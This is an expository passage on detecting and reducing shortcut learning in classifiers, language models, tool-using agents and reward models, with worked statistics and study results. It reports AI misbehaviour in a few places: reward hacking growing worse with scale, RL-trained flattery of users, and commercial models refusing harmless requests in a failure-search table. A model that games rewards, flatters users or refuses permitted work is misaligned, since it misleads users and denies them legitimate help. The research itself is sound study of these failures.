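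A group of errors shows where the model fails but not why. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, point out that such a group may reflect one misleading cue, several cues or a lack of evidence for the right answer. For example, the model might fail on cows on beaches because they are small and far away in the photos. The method also can't find these errors if the held-out data contain no cows on beaches.

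### Heatmaps of influential pixels

A heatmap colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the model's answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation is one way to make one. It starts from the score for that answer and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, back to the pixels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a well-known case of a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

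Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heatmaps so that people don't have to study thousands of them one at a time. For example, it groups horse photographs whose heatmaps highlight the same corner, and a person then looks at the photographs to see what is in that corner. This works well when the shortcut is a tag that always appears in the same place. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort images into groups, it worked poorly with complex features and with very small minority groups.

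A heatmap also doesn't show which property of a region matters. Heat on a cow's body can mean that the model uses the animal's shape or that it uses brown fur. Some shortcuts have no particular location, like the traces of the hospital that Zech and colleagues found in most regions of a chest X-ray. Wang and Lu (2026) report in *Inference Dynamics* that a cue's influence becomes less concentrated at its original position as the image passes through the network's layers, so a heatmap taken from a late layer may point to the wrong place.

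If the developer already suspects an attribute, such as gender, comparing several models can make heatmaps more specific. Achara and colleagues use three: the model under examination, one trained to predict the attribute, and one trained to predict the label from data in which the attribute is roughly balanced. They divide each image into a grid and rank the squares by heat for each model. Then they look for squares that the examined model and the attribute model both rank higher, or both rank lower, than the balanced model's ranking would suggest.

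Grouping images by these squares revealed several patterns with different error rates within a single dataset. One average heatmap would have hidden them. But squares are also highlighted when both models give them less weight than expected, so the models don't always use the highlighted squares.

### Training on part of the input

A developer can also train a new model on only part of the input. In MNLI, the label describes how the second sentence of a pair relates to the first, so the second sentence alone should not reveal it. Gururangan and colleagues tested this in 2018 with models that saw only the second sentence, called the hypothesis. If such a model predicts the label better than guessing, the second sentences contain unintended clues.

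Ravuru and Srivastava report that negation words appear in the second sentence of 31.6% of contradictions, and that 53% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions. If the three labels are equally common, about 20% of all pairs have a negation there. If the pairs with a negation that aren't contradictions divide evenly between the other two labels, a rule that answers "contradicts" for every pair with a negation and "follows" for the rest would be right on about 39% of pairs, compared with 33% for guessing. A trained model can combine many such clues.

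This result describes the dataset, and a model that reads both sentences may not use the same clues. A 2022 paper by Srikanth and Rudinger on natural language inference (NLI), the task in MNLI, makes this point in its title: *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. The test also misses any shortcut that involves both parts of the input, such as the word overlap that misled BERT badly on HANS, because a model that reads only one sentence can't detect it.

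For photographs, the equivalent is to train a model on backgrounds with the animals cut out. The hole must not have the animal's outline, or the model can still identify the animal by its shape.

### Editing one attribute

The most direct test changes one attribute of an input, leaves the rest as it was and compares the model's two answers. Let $c$ stand for the lungs in a chest X-ray, $s$ for the presence of a marker and $u$ for everything else in the image. If $f$ is the model's probability of pneumonia, the marker's effect on this prediction is

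$$f(c, s = 1, u) - f(c, s = 0, u)$$

Erasing the marker is an intervention, $do(s = 0)$, on the model's input, because the developer sets the marker regardless of the hospital. The developer does not need to adjust for the hospital, since both versions of the X-ray show the same lungs. The developer can run the model on both versions, whereas a doctor can never observe one patient both with and without a treatment at the same moment.

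The outcome in this experiment is the model's prediction. If erasing the marker lowers the predicted probability from 0.7 to 0.5, the marker caused part of the prediction. Erasing the marker doesn't change the patient's illness, so the experiment doesn't test whether markers cause pneumonia.

It also doesn't show that the attribute is a shortcut, because erasing the shadow on the lung, which is the core feature, would lower the probability too. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) leave the analyst to judge which dependences are spurious for a given use. They call a model counterfactually invariant to an attribute if changing the attribute never changes the model's prediction. This invariance can also serve as a training goal.

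They define the changed input as the one that would have existed if the attribute had been different, a standard most edits don't meet. For example, an enthusiastic customer might write a longer review, so if the same customer had disliked the shoes, the review might have been shorter as well as less positive. Replacing "Great shoes!" with "Bad shoes!" changes only the adjective. Comparing the model's predictions on the two versions therefore measures how much it relies on that word, not on everything that changes with the customer's opinion.

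A test can also miss shortcuts if it counts changed answers instead of measuring changes in the score. Suppose an ideal learner has eight independent shortcuts that each match the label 95% of the time. Each adds 2.94 to the log-odds, for a total of 23.6 when they all agree. Reversing one lowers the total to 17.7 but doesn't change the answer. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted shortcuts. A test that counted changed answers found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test based on the change in score found all eight.

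### Reading a test with 200 pairs

Suppose a developer takes 200 photographs of cows on grass, all of which the classifier labels "cow", and uses an image generator to replace the grass with sand. The classifier labels 60 of the edited photographs (30%) "camel". With 200 photographs, the 95% margin of error for that rate is about 6 percentage points.

Some of these flips may have nothing to do with sand, because any edit disturbs an image. The developer therefore needs a placebo edit, which uses the same generator to replace each meadow with another meadow. Suppose this flips 10 answers, or 5%. The sand then seems to account for about 25 percentage points. Alavi found that the choice of placebo matters a great deal. When their effects were compared with those of simple pixel changes, 10 of 30 irrelevant edits looked like shortcuts, but none did when compared with another edit of the same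 kind.

The placebo can't reveal a change that occurs only on sand. The image generator also learned from photographs, so it may add camel features when it puts a cow on sand. Suppose it has given 20 of the cows on sand a hump. A reviewer who hasn't seen the classifier's answers identifies these 20 images, and 18 of them flipped. "Camel" is a reasonable answer for a cow with a hump, so those flips aren't evidence of a shortcut. That leaves 180 valid edits with 42 flips, or 23%. If the placebo flipped 9 of the same 180, the best estimate of the ground's effect is about 18 points, give or take 7.

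If nobody has time to check all the edits, a random sample still gives an estimate of the share $\delta$ that changed the animal. With $F$ for the overall share of flips, the share of flips among the sound edits must satisfy

$$\frac{F - \delta}{1 - \delta} \;\leq\; \text{flips among sound edits} \;\leq\; \frac{F}{1 - \delta}$$

For $F = 0.30$ and $\delta = 0.10$, the limits are 22% and 33%, before subtracting the placebo rate.

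An edit that weakens the core feature without changing the right answer is harder to interpret. If the generator blurs the cow's legs while replacing the grass with sand, the animal is still a cow, but either the blur or the sand could have changed the model's prediction. The developer can test the effect of the blur separately by blurring the legs and keeping the grass.

Failed edits make a model look better than it is. Alavi checked generated edits automatically, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones had changed the background. If only 30% of the 200 cow photographs had ended up with sand, a classifier that relied entirely on the ground would have flipped only 30% of its answers. Wang and Lu discard pairs in which the removal failed, other content changed or the edit left obvious traces. Such pairs have to be discarded before anyone interprets the flip rate.

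### UNMASK: from patterns in text to verified reliance

Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to search a text dataset for correlations and then test which of them a model relies on by editing the text. GPT-4o reads small batches from 5,000 MNLI sentence pairs, without the labels, and proposes surface patterns. Each pattern comes with a line of Python that checks whether a pair has it, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation.

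Running the code on all 5,000 pairs shows which patterns go with which label. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and remain significant after a correction for the number of tests. It must then pass again on the 30% of the pairs that UNMASK held back. From 625 proposals, the program got 172 distinct working patterns and kept ten that combined a strong association with reasonable frequency and precision.

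For the editing test, GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern without changing the relation between the sentences. The code confirms that the pattern is gone. A different model, Qwen3-32B, then labels the new pair without seeing the intended label, and UNMASK rejects the edit if the two labels differ. UNMASK counts a pattern as used by the classifier if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

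| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 points | Yes | No |
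| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | No | No |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, used six. Both had learned the task from the same MNLI pairs, so correlations in those pairs can't explain the difference. Before editing anything, Ravuru and Srivastava checked pairs where a pattern was present but its usual label was wrong. Both models gave the usual label too often for all ten patterns, so errors alone didn't reveal the difference.

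RoBERTa was judged not to use three patterns that BERT used, but each of those results is based on only 47 to 78 pairs, too few to rule out a small effect. The evidence for the last row of the table is even weaker. Ravuru and Srivastava present it as a strong correlation that neither model uses, but only 27 pairs passed the checks. BERT's average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for two patterns it was judged to use, and the test had only about a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so BERT may or may not use this pattern.

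Faulty edits could explain some of the smaller effects. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted MNLI edits and found that 45 had kept the right label. If 10% of edits change the label, even a perfect classifier's average probability for the old label would fall by up to 10 percentage points. The patterns that only BERT used are evidence against this explanation, because faulty edits should have lowered RoBERTa's probabilities as well.

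On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, UNMASK also selected ten patterns, and both models used all of them. Six contained words for identity groups, such as Muslims or black people. Together, these six covered six of the eight groups annotated in the data, although UNMASK had no access to the annotations. By contrast, the ten single words most associated with toxicity were all insults.

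On CivilComments, removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" had the largest effect, a fall of 66.8 points for BERT. The size of the fall does not show that these terms are a shortcut, because an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic. Removing it may make the comment milder even if it still counts as toxic. UNMASK also removed several patterns at once where they occurred together, so each figure is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

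Film reviews gave the opposite result. Words such as "terrible" and "superb" had odds ratios of around 5 with the label, but none of the 13 testable patterns counted as used, and BERT's probabilities moved by less than 1 point on average. An edited review must stay as negative as the original, so it has to express the criticism in other words, which BERT may respond to instead. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on particular words, but it may still use them when they are present.

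UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a line of code can detect, so it misses those based on topic or tone. BERT and RoBERTa are also small by current standards, and since they differ from each other, a newer model may not use the same patterns.

### An agent that tests image models

Code can't search photographs for words as it can search text. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, therefore used SAIA, an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to look for shortcuts. For a concept such as "teacher", SAIA looks at the images that the model being tested scores highest, proposes an attribute the model may rely on, and generates or edits images to test the idea. It then checks its conclusion on new images with and without the attribute. If the model's scores don't separate the two sets clearly, SAIA starts another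 round.

To test whether SAIA names the right attribute, Li and colleagues built 130 models, each designed to rely on an attribute they had chosen. Each model combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score when that attribute was missing. One, for example, gave birds a lower score when they were not on a beach. GPT-4 compared SAIA's descriptions with those of three simpler methods and judged SAIA's closer to the truth about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

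They also built ten models that relied on two attributes. When the model needed both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, SAIA found both in 80% of cases. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only 20%. If either wood or a beach is enough, changing the wood to metal in a beach photograph leaves the score unchanged, just as one of eight shortcuts can be masked by the others. Li and colleagues think that SAIA tends to stop after finding one attribute. Alavi instead retrains the model to ignore each shortcut found and searches again. In one run on bird photographs with both a misleading background and a watermark, the search found the watermark only in the second round.

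SAIA also examined two widely used models. It reported that CLIP, which matches images with text, recognises teachers partly by classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Nobody planted these attributes, so there is no known answer to check the reports against. The evidence is the models' scores on images that SAIA generated. The final check compares separate images rather than edited versions of the same image, so pictures with a classroom may differ from those without one in other ways too.

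SAIA did less well on models deliberately built to rely on an unusual cue, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons on men. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent's expectations limit which ideas it tries. If so, it will tend to miss the shortcuts that a human reviewer would also fail to guess.

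## Checking language models and tool-using agents

A language model such as GPT-4o has no single label to predict. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large mixture of text, then to imitate example conversations. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes whole responses, and training makes responses that receive a high reward more likely. An agent is a language model that can also call tools, such as a web search, while it works on a task.

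In language models and tool-using agents, a shortcut can determine an action or the score that one model gives another model's response. The groups are unknown, so a developer has to guess which cue matters before calculating worst-group accuracy. The developer can still run the editing test by adding a cue to a prompt and comparing how often the model takes a given action with and without it.

Many cues probably come from the later stages of training, because developers combine separate datasets for those stages, each meant to teach one behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in Tülu 3, a model whose training data Ai2, its developer, has published. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses come from one set of programming exercises. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested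 code. The likely causal graph is formal wording ← source dataset → code in the response, which has the same shape as the graph for the hospital marker.

### A cue that triggers the wrong tool

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a cue of this kind in an agent's training. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that could call a web search or a Python interpreter. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which usually need a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need Python. They added a short piece of text to every factual question and left the mathematics problems unchanged. In one version, the text was a line naming a web index as the question's source.

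The causal graph is cue ← type of question → useful tool. The cue doesn't make a search more useful, so its correlation with the useful tool is spurious by Pearl's definition. The agent made eight attempts at each training question, and the reward depended only on the final answer. If the attempts with a search succeeded more often, training made a search more likely after that prompt, which included the cue.

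The researchers then gave the trained agent mathematics problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched. They used new problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

| Cue in training | Search rate on DeepMath, without → with cue | Search rate on GSM8K, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Line naming a web index | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
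| The tag "REFERENCE" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

An agent was trained on the same questions without any cue, and its search rate on these problems never exceeded 4%, so the cues had little effect on an agent that had not been trained with them.

Testing only the final answers could easily miss this. With the web-index line, the search rate was more than 40 times as high, but accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without it. An agent can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. The answer-tag instruction lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

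The reverse experiment produced almost no shortcut. When the researchers added code-like cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems in training, the cues hardly increased the use of Python on factual questions. According to Yang and colleagues, training had little successful Python use to reinforce, so the agent did not learn to associate the cues with Python. Its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50% during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%.

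The cue's meaning also mattered. Code-like cues on the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, raised the search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. The agent apparently connects a phrase with searching much more easily when the phrase already suggests looking something up.

Yang and colleagues suggest that agents may become more prone to such shortcuts as they get better at using a tool. Their evidence is weak because they compared one tool that the agent learned to use with one that it didn't, and the two tools differ in other ways. Training the agent on easier mathematics until it used Python well, then repeating the test, would show whether skill or another difference between the tools explains the result.

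They also varied the share of training questions with the answer-tag instruction that were factual. When that share was 80%, the instruction raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. Each figure comes from a single training run, so although this looks like a threshold, the drop could occur at a different share in another run.

To remove the shortcut, the researchers changed the reward so that the agent lost 0.5 points for every tool call that a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. A correct answer after one unnecessary search earned 0.5 instead of 1. With this reward, the search rate on mathematics problems with a cue fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy did not fall. These results cover only mathematics, where an agent that never searched would do just as well. A developer should check that the agent still searches when a factual question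 requires it.

The cues in this experiment were artificial, but Murray and colleagues found a similar one that occurred naturally in Tülu 3's training data. The questions in one mathematics set often contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the answers used a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it has to invent the program's output. Adding LaTeX marks to other mathematics problems, without changing their content, increased the model's use of the library by 50% and lowered its accuracy. The effect persisted after a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

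### Sentence structure and subject area

A cue can also be a grammatical pattern. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied "syntactic templates" (sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun). If questions about geography usually follow one template and questions about food another, a model can use the template to guess what kind of answer to give. The causal graph is template ← subject area → kind of answer.

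The researchers built a training set of 21,606 sentences from facts in Wikipedia, with a separate template for each kind of fact. One template linked places to their countries, and another linked works to their genres. The sentences said only that two things were associated, so the wording gave no hint of the kind of fact. The researchers trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on these sentences, then asked for the same facts using either the usual template or one from another kind of fact. They also altered the wording in several ways.

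| Share of correct answers, usual template → another subject's | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Key words replaced by their opposites | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words of the same types | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase with another structure | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

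The second row is the most striking, because a model that answers "France" when asked where Paris is *not* located is making little use of the question's meaning. But the third row is evidence that the template alone does not determine the answer, since random words in the same template did not work. The models apparently needed a fluent sentence as well as the right sequence of word types.

The drop in the first row is also harder to interpret than it looks, because the wording was neutral and the template may have been the only sign of which fact the sentence was about. If a model is given a place name in the template for genres and doesn't name a country, it is arguably following the pattern in its training set.

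Shaib and colleagues then tested released models on existing tasks, including judging whether a tweet is positive or negative. When they replaced key words with synonyms, accuracy was much lower on templates from outside a tweet's usual set:

| Model | Usual templates | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% |

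The researchers couldn't see which templates had appeared with each example in a model's training data, so they counted a template as usual if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. This selects cases by their outcome, which can produce a gap in accuracy by itself. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, half are hard, with a 30% chance, and subject areas play no part. Of the prompts the model gets right the first time, 75% are easy, so it would also get 75% right when they are reworded. Of the prompts it gets wrong, only 12.5% are easy, so it would get 37.5% right when they are reworded. This gap of 37.5 percentage points is about as large as the one for OLMo-2-7B.

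Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they can't confirm that those models were trained on the relevant data. They also report that borrowed templates can change whether a model refuses a request.

Changing the training data gives stronger evidence, and Murray and colleagues did this for a pattern in Tülu 3. About 250 of its training examples correct questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to give corrections based on the form of the question, so it also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained new versions with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about true inventions, the models rejected true premises less often and still rejected over 90% of false ones.

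### Reward models that prefer length or style

In many cases no program can check whether a response is good, so developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. If it gives the responses scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses with high scores.

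Longer responses often win these comparisons, so the reward model can learn to give longer responses higher scores. Suppose it adds half a point for every 100 words. Adding 400 words of filler to a response then raises its score by 2 points, and the reward model predicts that people would prefer the padded version 88% of the time.

A reward model that favors longer responses may rank ordinary responses well, because longer responses were often better in its training data. During reinforcement learning, the language model breaks this correlation, since it can make a response longer without making it better. In Pearl's terms, the language model intervenes on length, while the reward model learned from observed lengths. *DynaCF* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can amplify the reward model's biases, including those toward length, formatting and confident wording.

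Whether the correlation is spurious depends on why people preferred the longer responses. One possible graph is length ← effort → quality → preference, where a writer who takes more trouble writes more and writes better. Length then has no effect on preference, and padding a response would not make people prefer it. But length could also affect preference directly, if raters are impressed by a long answer or don't read it closely. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) include this direct arrow in their graph in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They call the correlation spurious because they think length shouldn't affect preference, but it isn't spurious by the causal definition, since length does affect preference in their graph. A longer response could also be better because it includes a step the reader needs, and a reward model should keep that part of the correlation.

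A developer could distinguish the first two by asking people to compare responses with padded copies. If people don't prefer the padded copies but the reward model scores them higher, the reward model is wrong. If people do prefer them, the reward model has predicted their choices correctly, and the developer has to decide whether to train on those choices.

A reward model's scores can correlate with response length even if length doesn't affect them, because good responses may tend to be longer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and score for one reward model with 8 billion parameters. A correction intended to remove the length bias raised the correlation to 0.44 on this data. *RATE* (2024) instead estimates the causal effect of an attribute on the score by rewriting responses to change that attribute. The rewrites need the same checks as edited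 photographs, because a program that shortens a response may also remove something useful.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on flattery, using Llama-3 8B. In their prompts, a user asks a question, suggests the correct answer and admits to being unsure. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred response in 80% of the training pairs and at the start of the rejected response in the other 20%. The graph for this experiment is label (preferred or rejected) → phrase, so the phrase is an effect of the label, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

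They compared an ordinary reward model with two versions that were penalized for scoring responses with and without the phrase differently. One penalty compared all responses together, and the other compared preferred and rejected responses separately. After reinforcement learning with each reward model, they sampled 50 responses to every test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

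| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Penalty over all responses together | 62.64% |
| Penalty within preferred and rejected responses | 19.78% |

The graph suggests why the last version did best. Of the training responses with the phrase, 80% were preferred, so even a reward model that scored only quality would score responses with the phrase higher on average than those without it. Forcing the two averages to match would penalise the model for scoring quality correctly. Among the preferred responses alone, the phrase is unrelated to quality, so there is no reason for the scores to differ.

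The improvement is probably smaller than the table suggests, because a single response without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, the drop from 92.67% to 19.78% would mean that this chance fell only from 99.8% to 96.8%. Prompts surely differ, so the true change could be larger. The share of individual responses with the phrase would have been a more informative measure. The phrase was also true in these prompts, since the user had suggested the correct answer, so the experiment measures a habit of speech and doesn't show whether the model would agree with a user who was wrong.

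Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained with a stronger penalty ranked shorter responses higher. Language models trained with these reward models also won more comparisons against the models they started from than did models trained with an ordinary reward model and a simple deduction for length.

### Does scale remove the problem?

The best comparisons use models of different sizes trained on the same data. In the experiment by Shaib and colleagues, the smallest OLMo-2 model lost 51 points when the templates were switched, and the largest lost 54. The largest model was much better at paraphrases of the usual sentences, but it also lost more on paraphrases when the subject changed.

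Murray and colleagues measured three unintended cues in the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3, which were trained on the same example conversations. One cue was the phrase "Write a Python function", which made the models leave out any introduction to their code. All three versions had clearly learned the cues, and the smallest followed them most consistently.

Commercial models are harder to compare because their makers don't publish their sizes or training data. Murray and colleagues searched for failures with a program that combines features of prompts, has a language model judge the responses, and reuses the features that led to bad responses. Each search ended with 75 prompts and responses, and the table shows how many responses were failures.

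| Model | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request | Writes unneeded code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 100% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 13% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13% | 100% | 4% |

Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, did far better than the other two on contradictions and refusals but slightly worse on unneeded code. These figures don't show how often the failures happen in normal use, because the program searched for prompts that cause them. Some are very easy to reproduce, however. Haiku 4.5 answered "no" in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" and in none of the trials of "2+5=7?".

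Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested newer models on sentence pairs from MNLI after removing all the nouns. A person would often find these pairs impossible to judge, but a model can still use clues such as "never". For chance accuracy $c$, they calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy without nouns} - c}{\text{normal accuracy} - c}$$

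The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model kept 68% of its advantage, and the 32-billion-parameter model kept 70%. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer clues, they kept 14% and 19%. The dataset therefore affected the results far more than model size did.

The models might have memorized MNLI's answers during training. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new pairs based on Wikipedia text from September 2026. Some pairs imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues.

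| Model | $R$, MNLI style | $R$, without the clues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% |

All eight models kept more of their advantage when the clues were present. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", the opposite was true for all seven models they tested this way. Memorized answers can't explain either result. Some of the differences are small, and there were only 168 pairs in one style and 148 in the other, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single difference.

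The experiment shows that current models can use these clues, but it is weaker evidence that they rely on them when the sentence is complete, because guessing from "never" is sensible when the nouns are missing. On complete sentences, the same models were right on 93% to 98% of the pairs without clues, at most 5 points below their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs. BERT, by contrast, failed on most of the HANS pairs where word overlap pointed to the wrong answer. The two tests differ, because the new pairs remove the clues while HANS reverses one, but the newer models can clearly reach the answer without the clues.

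Grok 4.7, which reasons step by step before answering, was the only model that kept nearly as much of its advantage on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). This could mean that reasoning reduces the use of shortcuts. However, the result comes from one model and 400 items per task, and Grok 4.7 followed the same pattern as the other models on the new pairs.

Results are similarly mixed for models that also process images. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 models from 16 families and found that the size and curation of the training data were the more reliable predictors of robustness to spurious correlations. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a larger open model did worse than a smaller one. When both were asked to reason step by step, the larger model typically lost its disadvantage, but it still did clearly worse in about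 a quarter of the cases. Shortcuts could explain these cases, but so could distracting wrong answers or differences in training data.

The clearest benefit of size is that further training removes shortcuts more easily. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) took models with deliberately planted faults and applied methods meant to make their answers more consistent. The methods suppressed planted spurious correlations substantially more in Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion parameters than in models with 7 to 20 billion. But reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task, got worse on average at 70 billion parameters, and none of the ten runs reduced it.

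A developer who replaces a model with a larger one therefore has to repeat the tests under the conditions in which people will use the new model. Murray and colleagues found far fewer failures in Claude models when they included the system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the models in its own products. A company that uses the same models without those instructions could see many more failures.

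## Reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut

A developer who finds that a classifier uses the ground to tell cows from camels can change the training data, the training objective or the finished model. The choice depends mostly on what the developer knows about each case. Group labels, which record both the label and the shortcut for every case, allow the most direct corrections. A developer without them may still know which hospital or year each case came from. A developer who knows neither has to guess which cases are in the minority from a model's mistakes.

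### Collecting and balancing data

In the collection of 10,000 cow and camel photographs, the ground matches the animal 97% of the time. Bringing this down to 50% would take 4,700 more photographs of cows on sand and as many of camels on grass. The ground would then carry no information about the animal, so even an ideal learner would ignore it. But the new photographs have to be varied. If one photographer took all the new pictures of cows on sand, the look of that camera's images could become the next shortcut.

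Editing existing photographs is cheaper, but the edits need the checks described earlier. Suitable edits to text are often hard to produce, and Veitch and colleagues warn that models trained on them may not generalise well.

A developer can also balance the groups already in the collection. Keeping 150 photographs from each group leaves only 600 of the 10,000. Multiplying the loss on each minority photograph by about 32 also balances the groups' total weight in training, and it keeps all the data. But such weights can have no effect if a large network memorises every photograph, as the experiments on model size showed.

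Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found that balancing the data did about as well on standard benchmarks as more complex methods (*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 2022). They also found that group labels matter more for choosing a model's settings than for training it.

Every successful correction lowers average accuracy if the core feature is noisy. When the animal's shape predicted the label correctly 80% of the time and the ground did so 95% of the time, the ideal learner classified 95% of all photographs correctly but none of the minority ones. Ignoring the ground would raise worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80% and lower average accuracy from 95% to 80%.

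### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Balancing gives every group equal weight, even if one is much harder than the others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training cases in group $g$. As with worst-group accuracy, this covers every possible mix of the groups. Sagawa and colleagues update the model on all the groups, giving each group a weight that grows while the group's loss is high, because training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable.

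| Accuracy (average / worst group) | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, default settings | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty on weights | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA, default settings | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty on weights | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
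| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |
| MNLI, default settings | 82.5% / 65.7% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
| MNLI, early stopping | 82.8% / 66.0% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

With default settings, group DRO changed almost nothing on CelebA and MNLI. The networks fitted nearly every training case, so all the groups had a loss near zero and the new objective had nothing left to improve. (Sagawa and colleagues draw the same conclusion for Waterbirds, although worst-group accuracy there rose by 17 points.)

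A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, so it gets some of them wrong. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training did poorly on the minority and got only 35.7% of the worst group right even in the training data, while group DRO got 97.5% right. The regularised versions of group DRO had average accuracy 0.7 to 4.1 points lower than ordinary training at default settings.

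Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore suggest adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and the developer chooses $C$. This addition is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the landbirds on land.

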